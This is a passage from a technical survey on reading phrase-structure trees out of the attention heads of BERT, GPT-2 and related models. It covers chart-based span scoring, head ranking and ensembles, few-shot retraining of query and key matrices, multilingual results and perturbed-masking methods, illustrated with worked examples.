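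To turn the runs into scores, they kept only the largest weight in each row. If "the", "old" and "dog" all attend most to "dog", with weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the head adds their average, 0.6, to the score of the span "the old dog". They summed these scores over all 96 heads and rescaled them so that the average was 1 for each span length, because short runs are much more common than long ones. A chart parser then found the highest-scoring tree.

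Mareček and Rosa compared the trees they extracted for 1,000 sentences in each of three languages with trees from an automatic parser. Their lenient measure counts an extracted phrase as correct if it does not cross any reference phrase, so "old dog" is not an error. The English trees scored 32.8, against 26.8 for the better of two balanced-tree baselines and 22.3 for the same method on an untrained encoder. The best German and French encoders reached 43.6 and 44.2, about 9 and 13 points above the best baseline. Attention in these encoders therefore follows phrases to some extent. The English result is harder to judge because the English reference trees branch strongly to the right, as Mareček and Rosa note, but they did not score right-branching trees as a baseline.

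They also searched for the subset of heads that gave the best trees, and kept between 18 and 32 of the 96. Limisiewicz and Mareček list this share, "19% - 33%", as the syntactic heads in this model. Calling them syntactic is generous, because about a third came from the first layer, where most heads attend to the word itself or to a near neighbour, and Mareček and Rosa suspected that they had overtuned the selection.

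### Comparing every word in a span with every other

Kim, Li and Lee brought chart parsing to BERT and its relatives, in a method that they first released in April 2020 and published in final form in 2021. Their score is a cost, so lower is better. A single word costs 0, and a longer span from word *i* to word *j* costs

$$s_{\text{span}}(i,j) = s_{\text{comp}}(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j}\big[s_{\text{span}}(i,k) + s_{\text{span}}(k+1,j)\big]$$

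The first term measures how badly the words of the span fit together. The second is the lowest total score of any division of the span into two parts, where each part's score already includes the best way to divide it further.

Kim, Li and Lee tried two versions of the first term. The pair score is the average distance over all pairs of words in the span:

$$s_p(i,j) = \binom{j-i+1}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i \le x < y \le j} f\big(g(w_x), g(w_y)\big)$$

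As before, *g* fetches a word's attention distribution in the chosen head, and *f* is the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance. The characteristic score compares each word with the average distribution of the span, **c**:

$$s_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{x=i}^{j} f\big(g(w_x), \mathbf{c}\big), \qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{y=i}^{j} g(w_y)$$

Both scores are 0 when all the rows in the span are identical, and they grow as the rows differ more. For a ten-word span, the pair score needs 45 comparisons and the characteristic score needs ten. Both scores are low for a run of words that attend to the same token, and also for a run of words that divide their attention among several tokens in the same way. Mareček and Rosa's single largest weight would miss the second kind of run.

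The pair score for "chased a cat" is the average distance between its pairs of words. With invented distances of 0.22 between "chased" and "a", 0.05 between "a" and "cat", and 0.20 between "chased" and "cat", the score is 0.47/3 = 0.157. Splitting after "chased" leaves "a cat", which scores 0.05, for a total of 0.207. Splitting before "cat" leaves "chased a", which scores 0.22, for a total of 0.377. The parser chooses the first split because its total is lower, and it uses 0.207 for this span when calculating the total for the whole sentence.

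With three words the neighbour method would have made the same choice. The benefit appears when one word has an odd row. Suppose that in "the old dog slept" the head treats "old" unusually, and the distances are:

| | old | dog | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| **old** | | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| **dog** | | | 0.40 |

The neighbour method uses only the values for neighbouring words, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.40. It splits at the largest and returns ((the old) (dog slept)). The chart method also uses the 0.06 between "the" and "dog", which gives the span "the old dog" a score of 0.297. Leaving out the whole sentence's score, which is the same for every tree, the total is 0.707 for (((the old) dog) slept) and 0.81 for the neighbour method's tree. The chart method picks the tree with the lower total, which keeps the subject "the old dog" together.

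Scoring whole spans does not always recover the subject. With the same odd row in "the old dog chased a cat", and distances of 0.45 to 0.50 between the subject's words and the object's, the best-scoring tree splits off "the" and "old" one at a time, so "the old dog" is again not a constituent. A large span averages over so many pairs that one odd row hardly raises its average distance.

### The chart

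A six-word sentence has 42 possible binary trees, and a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. The CKY (Cocke–Kasami–Younger) algorithm finds the best-scoring tree without listing them all. The best way to divide a span does not depend on how the rest of the sentence is divided, so the parser can calculate it once and store it.

The algorithm fills in a table, the chart, from short spans to long ones. It first records the score of every two-word span, then uses those scores to find the best split of every three-word span, and so on up to the whole sentence. It records where the best split of each span falls, then follows these splits from the whole sentence down to single words.

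For *n* words, the algorithm compares (*n*³ − *n*)/6 possible splits, which is 35 for six words and 1,330 for 20. Doubling the length of a long sentence multiplies the work by about eight, compared with at most about four for top-down splitting. Kim, Li and Lee name this extra computation as a limitation of their method. The paper's formula for a tree's score also differs from its recursion, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. The formula sums $s_{\text{span}}$ over the tree's constituents, but $s_{\text{span}}$ already includes the scores of a constituent's parts, so the sum counts a small constituent again for every larger one above it. The recursion counts each constituent once.

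Exact search matters more for span scores than for distances between neighbouring words, which fit only one tree. Two high-scoring spans may partly overlap, so they can't both be in the tree, and the parser has to choose between them.

### A gain for BERT and none for GPT-2

Li and colleagues tabulate results from both methods for eight models, each time using the single head or layer that did best on the annotated development set. The scores are sentence-level F1 on the PTB test set, where right-branching trees score 39.4.

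| Model | Top-down | Chart | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.6 | 37.5 | +4.9 |
| BERT-large | 36.7 | 41.5 | +4.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 38.0 | 41.0 | +3.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 38.6 | +4.8 |
| XLNet-base | 39.0 | 40.5 | +1.5 |
| XLNet-large | 37.3 | 39.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 35.4 | 34.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.8 | 38.5 | +0.7 |

With this change, BERT-large now scores above the right-branching trees, but only by two points, and BERT-base still scores below them. Neither GPT-2 model's score changes by more than a point.

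BERT's gain comes from both the new scores and the new search. For BERT-base, Kim, Li and Lee report 32.6 with top-down splitting, 35.3 with the pair score and 37.5 with the characteristic score. For BERT-large, the figures are 36.7, 40.6 and 41.5. Comparing figures from separate papers can make the gain look about twice as large. *Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, 2022) lists 32.4 for BERT-base with top-down splitting and 42.7 with chart parsing, but the second figure also combines the trees of many heads.

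Li and colleagues attribute their head-ranking method's poor results on GPT-2 to the model's triangular attention matrix. They do not explain why chart parsing brings no gain on GPT-2, but the matrix's shape may be the reason for that too. When a GPT-2 head spreads its attention evenly, top-down splitting returns right-branching trees, which match English fairly well even though such a head carries no information about syntax.

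Chart parsing takes some of this away. For the even head, the Hellinger distance between words *i* and *j*, with *i* the earlier, works out as

$$\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{i/j}}$$

With the pair score, the right-branching tree still has the lowest total for six words. For 16 words its total is 4.70, leaving out the score of the whole sentence, while a balanced tree's is only 4.50. The right-branching tree consists largely of long spans, and in this head the first and last words of a long span have very different rows: those of words 9 and 10 are 0.23 apart, but those of words 9 and 16 are 0.50 apart. A balanced tree consists mostly of short spans, whose rows are alike. Many PTB sentences have more than 16 words, so a GPT-2 head with this pattern would lose much of its advantage.

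The same property makes constituents harder to recover from heads that do follow phrases. A later word in GPT-2 can attend to tokens that an earlier word cannot, so the attention rows of two words tend to become less similar as the distance between them grows, even inside one constituent. As a result, a long verb phrase scores as less cohesive.

This calculation is for an idealised head, but one of Kim's results fits it. Kim reran the chart method with only the pair score and the Hellinger distance. GPT-2's best single head scored 34.5, while the merged trees of its best layer scored 26.4, far below right-branching. For BERT-base in the same setup, the best layer scored slightly higher than the best head (35.3 against 34.1). If most GPT-2 heads still produced right-branching trees under chart parsing, the merged trees should have scored closer to 39.

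### Reading the weights themselves

Kim, Li and Lee measure whether two words attend to the same things. One can instead measure whether the words attend to each other. In a head where "the" and "old" both attend to "dog", their rows of attention weights are nearly identical, although they may give each other almost no attention. In *Unsupervised and Few-Shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, a 2023 summary of their 2022 paper, Zeng and Xiong use the weights directly, so their approach is closer to Mareček and Rosa's first method than to Kim, Li and Lee's. They used only BERT.

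Their first parser, UPOA, scores each possible split by averaging all the attention weights between words on the left and words on the right, in both directions. It splits where the average is lowest. For the split between "the old dog" and "chased a cat", it averages 18 of the 36 cells in the attention matrix.

Their second parser, UPIO, scores spans. The inside association is the average weight among the words of the span:

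$$s_{\text{in}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{(y-x+1)^2}\sum_{i=x}^{y}\sum_{j=x}^{y} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight from word *i* to word *j*. The outside association, $s_{\text{out}}$, is the average weight, in both directions, between words in the span and words elsewhere in the sentence. The span's score is $s_{\text{in}} - s_{\text{out}}$, and a split's score is the sum of its two parts' scores. Unlike Kim, Li and Lee's score, this one is higher for better spans.

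For "a cat" in the six-word sentence, four cells lie inside the span and 16 link it to other words. If the four cells sum to 1.6 and the other 16 sum to 0.8, the inside association is 0.40, the outside association is 0.05, and the score is the difference, 0.35.

Zeng and Xiong ran each parser with greedy top-down splitting and with a chart. These are corpus-level F1 scores on the PTB test set, from a BERT-base that they had trained further on the treebank's raw text, with the weights of three heads averaged:

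| Parser | Greedy | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| UPOA (attention across the split) | 50.9 | 22.4 |
| UPIO (inside minus outside) | 45.5 | 50.3 |

Exact search raises UPIO's score by almost five points but lowers UPOA's to about that of random trees, 21.6. Zeng and Xiong explain that the outside association of smaller spans does not help decide where to split a larger one. A three-word example shows that it can be badly misleading.

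Suppose the average attention in both directions is 0.02 between "chased" and "a", 0.10 between "chased" and "cat", and 0.40 between "a" and "cat". Splitting after "chased" cuts an average of 0.06, and splitting before "cat" cuts 0.25, so the greedy parser keeps "a cat" together. The chart parser instead minimises the sum of the attention cut at every split in the tree. The correct tree also has to split "a" from "cat", so its total is 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. The wrong tree, ((chased a) cat), totals 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27, so the chart parser chooses it. Separating two closely linked words early, inside a larger span, lowers the total because their high attention is averaged with lower values. For any three words, the chart parser groups the adjacent pair with the weaker link, while the greedy parser groups the pair with the stronger one. An exact search therefore helps only when the total it optimises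 is a sensible measure of a tree.

Removing the outside association from UPIO, which leaves a span score similar to Mareček and Rosa's (2018), lowered its F1 from 50.3 to 41.1. In these heads, weak links to the rest of the sentence evidently mark a phrase as much as strong links within it do.

These scores are much higher than those of Kim, Li and Lee's method with a single head or layer. The extra training on raw text does not explain the gap, since the original BERT had sentence-level scores of 50.9 with UPOA and 50.4 with UPIO. Averaging three heads does not explain it either, because UPOA reached 48.4 with one. The experiments differ in other ways, including the version of BERT, but a gap of more than ten points suggests that the attention between words is a better guide to BERT's phrases than the similarity of the words' rows. However, Zeng and Xiong used annotated trees to choose their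 heads. With all 144 heads averaged and no tuning, the original BERT scored 39.6 with UPOA.

They say that last result is worse than that of Li and colleagues' fully unsupervised parser, which they list at 42.7. But in Li and colleagues' own table, BERT-base reaches 42.7 only when its heads are chosen using annotated trees, and the fully unsupervised parser scores 37.1.

Whole-span scores can still miss most verb phrases. With the original BERT, UPOA recovered only 33.2% of them, compared with 71% for right-branching trees, though it recovered 78.5% of prepositional phrases and 65.6% of noun phrases. The neighbour method's reliance on the two words at each gap is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that extracted trees miss verb phrases.

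### Retraining two matrices on a few trees

An attention head computes each weight by comparing two vectors, a query for the word that attends and a key for the word it may attend to. The head makes each vector by multiplying the word's hidden state by a learned matrix. Zeng and Xiong noticed that heads in the same layer gave trees of very different quality, although the heads all start from the same hidden states. The difference must come from the query and key matrices, so Zeng and Xiong tried to learn better ones.

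They replaced the matrices of one layer with a single large pair, initialised by joining the matrices of the layer's 12 heads, and froze the rest of BERT. Each training tree gives the correct split for each of its spans. The scoring formulas are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the matrices to make the correct splits score highest. The trained versions of UPOA and UPIO, called FPOA and FPIO, both worked best at layer 8. The table gives average F1 on the PTB test set, with a standard supervised parser, also built on BERT, for comparison.

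| Annotated training trees | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPOA | 48.4 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| FPIO | 53.7 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Supervised parser | 27.2 | 38.3 | 47.8 | 57.6 |

UPIO, tuned on five trees, reached 49.5 at best. Training on ten trees adds about four points to that score, and training on 80 adds about 19. The inside association made little difference to the untrained parser, but it helps the trained parser at every training set size, with a smaller gain when there are thousands of trees.

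These gains are evidence about BERT's hidden states more than about its attention. FPIO is effectively a probe, because its two new matrices, with about 1.2 million weights in total, compute an attention pattern that BERT itself never uses. The small number of examples it needs suggests that phrase structure is easy to find in the hidden states of layer 8. Zeng and Xiong also found that projecting to more than about 100 dimensions, out of 768, brought little further gain.

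### Other languages

Kim, Li and Lee also tested their method on nine languages with four multilingual models, combining the trees of the best heads for each language. The chart's advantage was usually small outside English. With multilingual BERT, the pair score raised the result for English from 40.3 to 45.0, but for French only from 42.9 to 44.6, for German from 39.3 to 40.6 and for Hebrew from 42.3 to 42.5.

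On Korean, top-down splitting scored highest in three of the four multilingual models, and the pair score led by 0.8 in the fourth, the large version of XLM-R. With multilingual BERT, top-down splitting scored 52.1, against 50.9 for the pair score and 49.8 for the characteristic score. With a BERT trained only on Korean, it led by nearly four points (51.1 against 47.4). Kim, Li and Lee suppose that some property of the language is responsible but leave the question open.

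The highest score that binary trees can reach is much lower on the German treebank than on the Korean one, and multilingual BERT gets closer to the limit in German than in Korean. Korean's high scores therefore do not mean that these models represent Korean phrases better than German ones.

Zeng and Xiong chose heads using English trees and applied them to eight other languages. UPOA beat the top-down version of Kim, Li and Lee's method in five of them, including Polish (46.4 against 42.3), but did far worse in Basque (27.2 against 41.1). Training the query and key matrices on English trees (FPOA) widened the differences. The table of results lists 80 training trees, while the text describes using the full PTB training set. FPOA's corpus-level score was about 10 points above UPOA's in Polish and 15 above it in Hebrew and Swedish, but 2.5 points below it in Korean and 7 below it in Basque.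 Korean and Basque usually put the verb last, so the matrices probably learned some English word order from the English trees.

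## Choosing and combining attention heads

A base-sized BERT or GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, most of which reflect phrase structure poorly. The zero-shot readouts described so far use only the head or layer that does best on the annotated development set. They ignore whatever the other heads could add, and they need hand-annotated trees, which zero-shot methods were meant to avoid.

### Merging the trees of several heads

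Kim, Li and Lee merge the trees of the *K* best heads, a method they call the top-K ensemble. They fix a distance formula, parse the development set with each head, and rank the heads by F1. Each of the *K* best heads then produces its own tree for a test sentence.

Trees can't be averaged, so the method turns each one back into a list of syntactic distances. The distance for a gap is the chart's score for the smallest constituent that contains the words on both sides of it. A constituent's score includes the scores of its parts, so a constituent never scores lower than one inside it. Unless scores tie, the list therefore reproduces the original tree. The method averages the *K* lists gap by gap and splits the sentence at the largest average, as the neighbour-distance method does.

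Suppose three heads give these (invented) distances:

| Gap | the / old | old / dog | dog / chased | chased / a | a / cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each head makes a different mistake. Head A splits off "the" first, head B cuts the subject in two, and head C groups "chased a". All three trees have an F1 of 0.57. Averaging the distances gives (((the old) dog) (chased (a cat))), which contains all three gold constituents and scores 0.86. The procedure doesn't rescale the lists, so heads whose rows differ more have more influence on the result.

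Kim, Li and Lee tried 5, 10, 20 and 30 heads and found 20 best. Li and colleagues report that merging trees in this way works better than averaging the heads' attention distributions and parsing once. Their figures for the chart parser, in sentence-level F1 on the PTB test set, are:

| Model | Best single head or layer | 20 best heads | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.5 | 42.7 | +5.2 |
| BERT-large | 41.5 | 44.6 | +3.1 |
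| GPT-2 | 34.5 | 38.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 38.5 | 39.8 | +1.3 |

Both BERT models now score clearly above right-branching trees (39.4), while GPT-2 still falls short and GPT-2 medium is about level. All eight models that Li and colleagues list improve, XLNet-large the most, at 6.7 points. The first column already allows for merging all the heads of one layer, so the improvement must come from combining layers or from leaving out bad heads.

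Kim, Li and Lee infer that the cues to phrase structure may be spread across a model instead of sitting in one head. This is reasonable, but the gain from combining heads doesn't by itself prove that different heads specialise in different phrases. Averaging twenty noisy copies of the same signal would also give a better tree, as long as their errors differed.

Merging also doesn't fix the readout's main weakness, which is finding verb phrases. In *Chart-based Zero-shot Constituency Parsing on Multiple Languages*, an earlier version of the same paper, Kim, Li and Lee (2020) report that the trees from XLNet-large's best ensemble, which scores 46.4, contain 62% of the noun phrases but only 31% of the verb phrases. Right-branching trees contain 71% of the verb phrases.

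### Ranking heads without annotated trees

Li and colleagues wanted to choose the heads without a development set because most languages have no treebank to take one from. They also point out that a model might have learned valid phrases that differ from the annotated ones, and selecting heads with annotated trees would miss the heads that reflect those phrases.

The chart parser finds the lowest-cost tree for each head. Ranking heads by the cost of these trees on raw sentences is a poor substitute for ranking them by F1, because the cost measures only how much the rows inside a constituent differ. If every word in a head attends to the same token, such as the full stop, all the rows are identical and every tree has a cost of zero. BERT has heads close to this. The top 30 heads of BERT-base by this ranking score 29.3 when merged, well below the 35.8 that all 144 heads reach without ranking.

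Li and colleagues make two changes. They subtract a cross-span term, which measures how far apart the two halves of each split are, so that a head gains from contrast between constituents as well as from similarity within them. They then multiply each span's cost by its share of the sentence's length:

$$s_{\text{span}}(i,j) = \frac{j-i+1}{n}\Big(s_{\text{comp}}(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j}\big[s_{\text{span}}(i,k) + s_{\text{span}}(k+1,j) - s_{\text{cross}}(i,k,j)\big]\Big)$$

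The cross-span term is either the average distance between words on the two sides or the distance between the two sides' average rows. The paper calls it a similarity, but its formulas compute a distance.

Three idealised heads show why the ranking needs both changes. The table gives each head's cost on the sentence "old dogs chase cats", which contains the phrases "old dogs" and "chase cats". The costs use the Hellinger distance and are averaged over the pair and characteristic scores. In each column, the head with the lowest cost ranks first.

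| Head | Original cost | With cross-span term | With length weight too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word attends to one shared token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The words of a phrase share a token, and each phrase has its own | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Every word attends only to itself | 2.39 | −0.61 | −0.38 |

The original cost ranks the head with identical rows first. With the cross-span term alone, the head in which every row is different ranks first, because it gets the full reward for contrast at every split. Most of this reward comes from the smallest spans, so weighting by length shrinks it, and the head that follows phrases then ranks first, though only narrowly in this example. Li and colleagues say that some noisy heads still rank high in practice.

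To choose how many heads to merge, Li and colleagues sort the heads by cost and cut the list where the cost rises most steeply, which should be where the heads stop being useful. The steepest rise is usually at one end of the list, so they search only between the 30th head and the point three quarters of the way down. They also tried taking the top 30 heads.

| Model | All heads | Top 30 by the ranking | Cut at the steepest rise | 20 heads chosen with annotated trees |
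|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 35.8 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| BERT-large | 33.2 | 36.1 | 38.7 | 44.6 |
| XLNet-base | 42.4 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-2 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 27.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 39.8 |

Without annotated trees, BERT-base scores 37.1, close to the 37.5 of its best head or layer chosen on the development set. Most of this score comes from merging the heads, since ranking them adds only 1.3 points over using all of them together. Ranking helps BERT-large much more (5.5 points) and XLNet-base hardly at all. Li and colleagues suggest that XLNet's syntactic knowledge is spread more widely over its heads.

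GPT-2 scores low because its attention matrix is triangular. In a BERT head, "the", "old" and "dog" can all attend to "dog", which gives them similar rows. In GPT-2, neither "the" nor "old" can attend to "dog", so no head can make every word in a noun phrase attend to its final noun. This limit and the built-in difference between the rows of distant words can together hide the difference in cost between a useful head and a useless one.

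Merging all of GPT-2's heads without ranking them scores just 26.1, nearly ten points less than for BERT-base, so the typical GPT-2 head is also a worse source of trees. Some heads are much better, since the 20 chosen with annotated trees score 38.5, but the ranking doesn't identify them.

### The grammar in the extracted trees

F1 compares brackets but doesn't evaluate the grammar behind them, so Li and colleagues trained a neural probabilistic grammar on the trees that their ranked heads produced. Because the trees have no labels, the grammar learns its own categories for words and phrases. They then mapped each learned category to the PTB label it matched most often and measured how many of the grammar's rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", were right.

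For BERT-base, 24.8% of the rules were right. The sensible comparison is the 46.2% achieved by the same kind of grammar trained on gold trees, since that grammar also has to guess the labels. The choice of trees had little effect on part-of-speech accuracy, with the grammar from BERT's trees assigning 64.4% of words to the right part of speech and the grammar from gold trees 66.1%.

Rule accuracy tends to rise with F1 across the models. BERT-large is an exception, with a higher F1 than BERT-base (38.7 against 37.1) but lower rule accuracy (22.3% against 24.8%). The grammars found short noun phrases but did poorly on large constituents. Frequent errors included attaching a past-tense verb to the noun phrase before it, as if "the old dog chased" were a unit, and attaching a preposition to the verb before it.

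### What a few annotated sentences can buy

A method that uses annotated sentences to choose its settings can be compared with a parser trained on those same sentences. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) made this comparison in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*. They tuned four unsupervised parsers on 15, 55 or 1,700 annotated PTB sentences and trained a standard supervised parser on the same sentences. The supervised parser took its word vectors from a small language model trained on the PTB's raw text and didn't use BERT.

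| Annotated sentences | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unsupervised parser, tuned on them | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser, trained on them | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised parser with extra tricks | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

The two extra techniques need no further annotation. One makes new training sentences by swapping constituents between the annotated trees, and the other retrains the parser on its own output for unannotated text. With both, 15 annotated sentences are enough for the supervised parser to score higher.

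Shi and colleagues' objection also applies directly to readouts from BERT and GPT-2, though they did not test these. Kim, Li and Lee's ensemble uses the 1,700 development sentences to pick its heads and reaches 42.7 with BERT-base. Training a parser on those sentences is a better way to get trees. The scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because the supervised parser may produce trees that aren't binary, but its lead of nearly 40 points is too large for this to change the conclusion.

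Shi and colleagues propose that researchers either tune without annotated trees, or use as few as possible and compare against a supervised parser trained on the same trees. Li and colleagues tuned without annotated trees, and their BERT-base score was 5.6 points lower than that of the ensemble chosen with them. Zeng and Xiong made the comparison with a supervised parser using 10 to 80 trees, and their retrained query and key matrices beat it. Kim, Li and Lee acknowledge that their method isn't entirely unsupervised and say the next step is to remove its dependence on annotation.

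Using annotated sentences to choose heads is also defensible, at least when the aim is to study the model. Choosing one of 348 settings takes between eight and nine bits of information from those sentences, and choosing 20 heads out of 144 takes about 80 bits. Neither is enough to teach a model English phrase structure, so most of what the extracted trees get right must come from BERT, from the parsing algorithm or from chance. A supervised parser's score of 81 shows how much a parser can learn from the 1,700 annotated trees, but it is not evidence about BERT.

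Shi and colleagues also caution that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that clash with a treebank's conventions, while a parser trained on even a few annotated sentences learns those conventions. F1 scores for both kinds of parser therefore partly measure agreement with the annotators. Testing extracted trees in a practical task, such as translation, might reveal merits that F1 misses.

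### What single heads are good at, and whether tasks need them

Even with the added right-branching bias, the best single BERT head in Luo's 2021 study only matched right-branching trees overall. But single heads did much better than those trees on some phrase types besides noun and adverb phrases. The best head for prepositional phrases recovered 57% of them, compared with 42% for right-branching trees, and the best head for adjective phrases recovered 46%, compared with 28%. The best head can differ by phrase type, which suggests some specialisation, but choosing the best of 144 heads on the test sentences inflates all these scores.

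Further training on a task changed this profile in ways that the overall F1 doesn't show. BERT's best head for prepositional phrases recovered 65% of them after training on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 51% after training on QQP, where it judges whether two questions mean the same. RoBERTa changed more than BERT. Training on QNLI raised the overall F1 of its best head from 39.6 to 44.0, the largest change in Luo's table.

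Luo also tested whether the heads that parse well matter for the tasks. Luo ranked the 12 heads in each layer by their parsing F1 before task training, switched off the best or worst *k* in every layer at once, and measured accuracy on QQP and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

In BERT, disabling the heads that parse best hurt performance on both QQP and MNLI more than disabling those that parse worst. With the seven worst disabled in every layer, 84 heads in all, QQP accuracy stayed above 80%. It was more than ten points lower with the seven best disabled instead. The results for RoBERTa were less consistent. On QQP, disabling up to six of the worst parsers per layer hurt more than disabling as many of the best, but beyond six, disabling the best hurt more. On MNLI, this reversal came after two per layer.

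The BERT result fits the idea that the model uses phrase structure, but it can also be explained without syntax. A head that attends mostly to a sentence marker or a full stop produces bad trees and may also contribute little to anything else. Removing such heads would be harmless even if no task depended on syntax. Removing a head also removes its other functions. Luo doesn't report a control that matches heads on general importance, and the result differs in RoBERTa, which is another reason not to rely on the one in BERT. Later studies intervene on the structure more directly.

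### The same heads in nine languages

XLM-R uses one set of heads for about a hundred languages. Kim, Li and Lee chose the 20 best heads for each of nine languages, all in layers 6 to 12. Most of these heads were chosen for several languages, and a few for all nine. Chance can't explain this last overlap, because nine random draws of 20 from the 84 heads in those layers would almost never all have a head in common.

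They also parsed the other eight languages with the heads chosen on English trees. With the characteristic score, the results for seven languages were within 1.5 points of those from each language's own best heads, and slightly better for French, Hebrew and Polish. The score for Korean fell by 5.4 points. Kim, Li and Lee note that the languages with small development sets (Hebrew, Polish and Swedish, with 500 to 800 sentences) tended to gain from the English heads, and suggest that a few hundred sentences may be too few to pick heads reliably.

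In Kim, Li and Lee's 2020 version, XLM-R lost 16.4 points on Polish with English heads, but in the final version it gained 0.2. The most likely reason for the change is that they left punctuation in the eight treebanks in 2020 and removed it for the final version. This is a reason not to read too much into any single cross-language comparison.

Li and colleagues' ranking also transfers from English. Heads ranked on raw English sentences parsed other languages better than heads ranked on raw sentences from those languages. For XLM-R, the average score over the eight languages other than English was 36.6 when heads were ranked on English sentences and 33.7 when they were ranked on each language's own. Li and colleagues suspect that the assumptions in their ranking suit some languages, or some treebanks, better than others. The useful heads may be common to many languages, but the ranking apparently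 works best on English.

### Heads that respond to phrases in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly locates heads by their effect on a model's output, or by patterns simpler than whole trees. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) comes closest to phrase structure. It had models translate noun phrases into languages that put the adjective before the noun, such as Dutch, or after it, such as French, and copied activations from one run into another to find which ones carried the word order. In Llama 3 8B, copying layer 14 activations into the French run made the model start with the adjective while still writing French. The output language changed only when activations from layer 17 or later were copied. Within the layers that set word order, single heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse 8B raised the probability of the copied order without much favouring the copied language. In the smaller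 mGPT, the most order-sensitive head also responded to the language.

That points towards a few specialised heads, as does *K-MSHC* (2025), which searched Gemma-9B for the smallest sets of heads sufficient for a task. For judging grammaticality, a few heads recurred in almost every such set. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a more spread-out pattern, in which the heads of one layer divide up attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. Some cover the last few tokens and others reach far back. The punctuation and line breaks mark the edges of clauses and sentences, which are coarser boundaries than the edges of noun phrases.

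*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small BERT models from scratch, each with 4 layers of 8 heads, and scored every head on dependency links during training. It found that different heads can score best for different grammatical relations, and that this specialisation lasted until training ended. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) studied heads that matter for translation. In two multilingual models, removing ten of these heads weakened the preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested.

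Neurons outside the attention heads are also candidates. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) presented text in which phrases and sentences recur at fixed rates, and looked for units whose activity rises and falls at the same rates. In all six models it tested, it found neurons in the feed-forward parts of the layers that followed phrases, sentences or both. A readout restricted to attention misses these neurons.

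None of these studies ranks heads by the constituency trees they yield, so they do not confirm or refute the figures for BERT and GPT-2. They also do not give an overall count of syntactic heads. When Graichen and colleagues sorted the 140 studies of internal mechanisms in their review by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine.

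## Trees from masking and altering words

A hidden state at layer 9 combines the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons up to that layer. Reading it directly gave poor trees, so several researchers instead alter the sentence and measure how much the hidden states change. Anything the alteration doesn't affect cancels out, and there is no need to choose which of 144 heads to read. However, this method requires many more runs of the model for each sentence.

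### One word's effect on another

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure how much one word matters to BERT's guess at another. To find the effect of "dog" on "the" in "the old dog chased a cat", they replace "the" with BERT's mask symbol, run the model and record the vector at that position. The vector now reflects only what the other five words suggest about the missing one. They then mask "dog" as well, run the model again and record the vector at the same position. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "dog" on "the". For any words *i* and *j*,

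$$f(i,j) = \lVert H(x \setminus \{i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{i,j\})_i \rVert$$

where $H(x \setminus \{i\})_i$ is the vector at position *i* when word *i* is masked. The first masking matters because an unmasked "the" would have a vector that mostly reflects "the" itself, whatever happened to "dog".

Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the drop in the probability BERT gives to the correct word. On dependency trees for short PTB sentences, the distance scored 58.6 and the drop in probability scored 52.7, so they kept the distance. A sentence of *n* words needs *n* runs with one mask and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 with two, for a total of 21 runs for six words and 210 for 20.

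The results fill a square matrix much like an attention matrix, except that it comes from the model's output and isn't symmetric. Here is an invented one, where each row belongs to the word that BERT is guessing and each column to the extra word masked:

| | the | old | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **old** | 2 | | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **dog** | 3 | 4 | | 3 | 1 | 2 |
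| **chased** | 1 | 1 | 4 | | 2 | 5 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | 6 |
| **cat** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | |

In one of the paper's real matrices, for a sentence containing "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "media" and "transitions" affect each other far more than "transitions" and "on" do. The words in each pair are adjacent, so distance in the sentence can't explain the difference, and the phrase boundary falls between "transitions" and "on".

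### Cutting the matrix into blocks

Wu and colleagues' parser, MART (matrix-based top-down parser), splits a sentence where impacts are high within each part and low between the parts. It scores each split by adding the average impact within the left part to the average within the right part, then subtracting the average impact between the parts in each direction. The split after "dog" scores 3.67 + 3.67 − 1.33 − 1.44 = 4.56, and the next-best split, after "chased", scores 3.88. MART therefore separates "the old dog" from "chased a cat" and repeats the procedure inside each part, which yields ((the (old dog)) (chased (a cat))).

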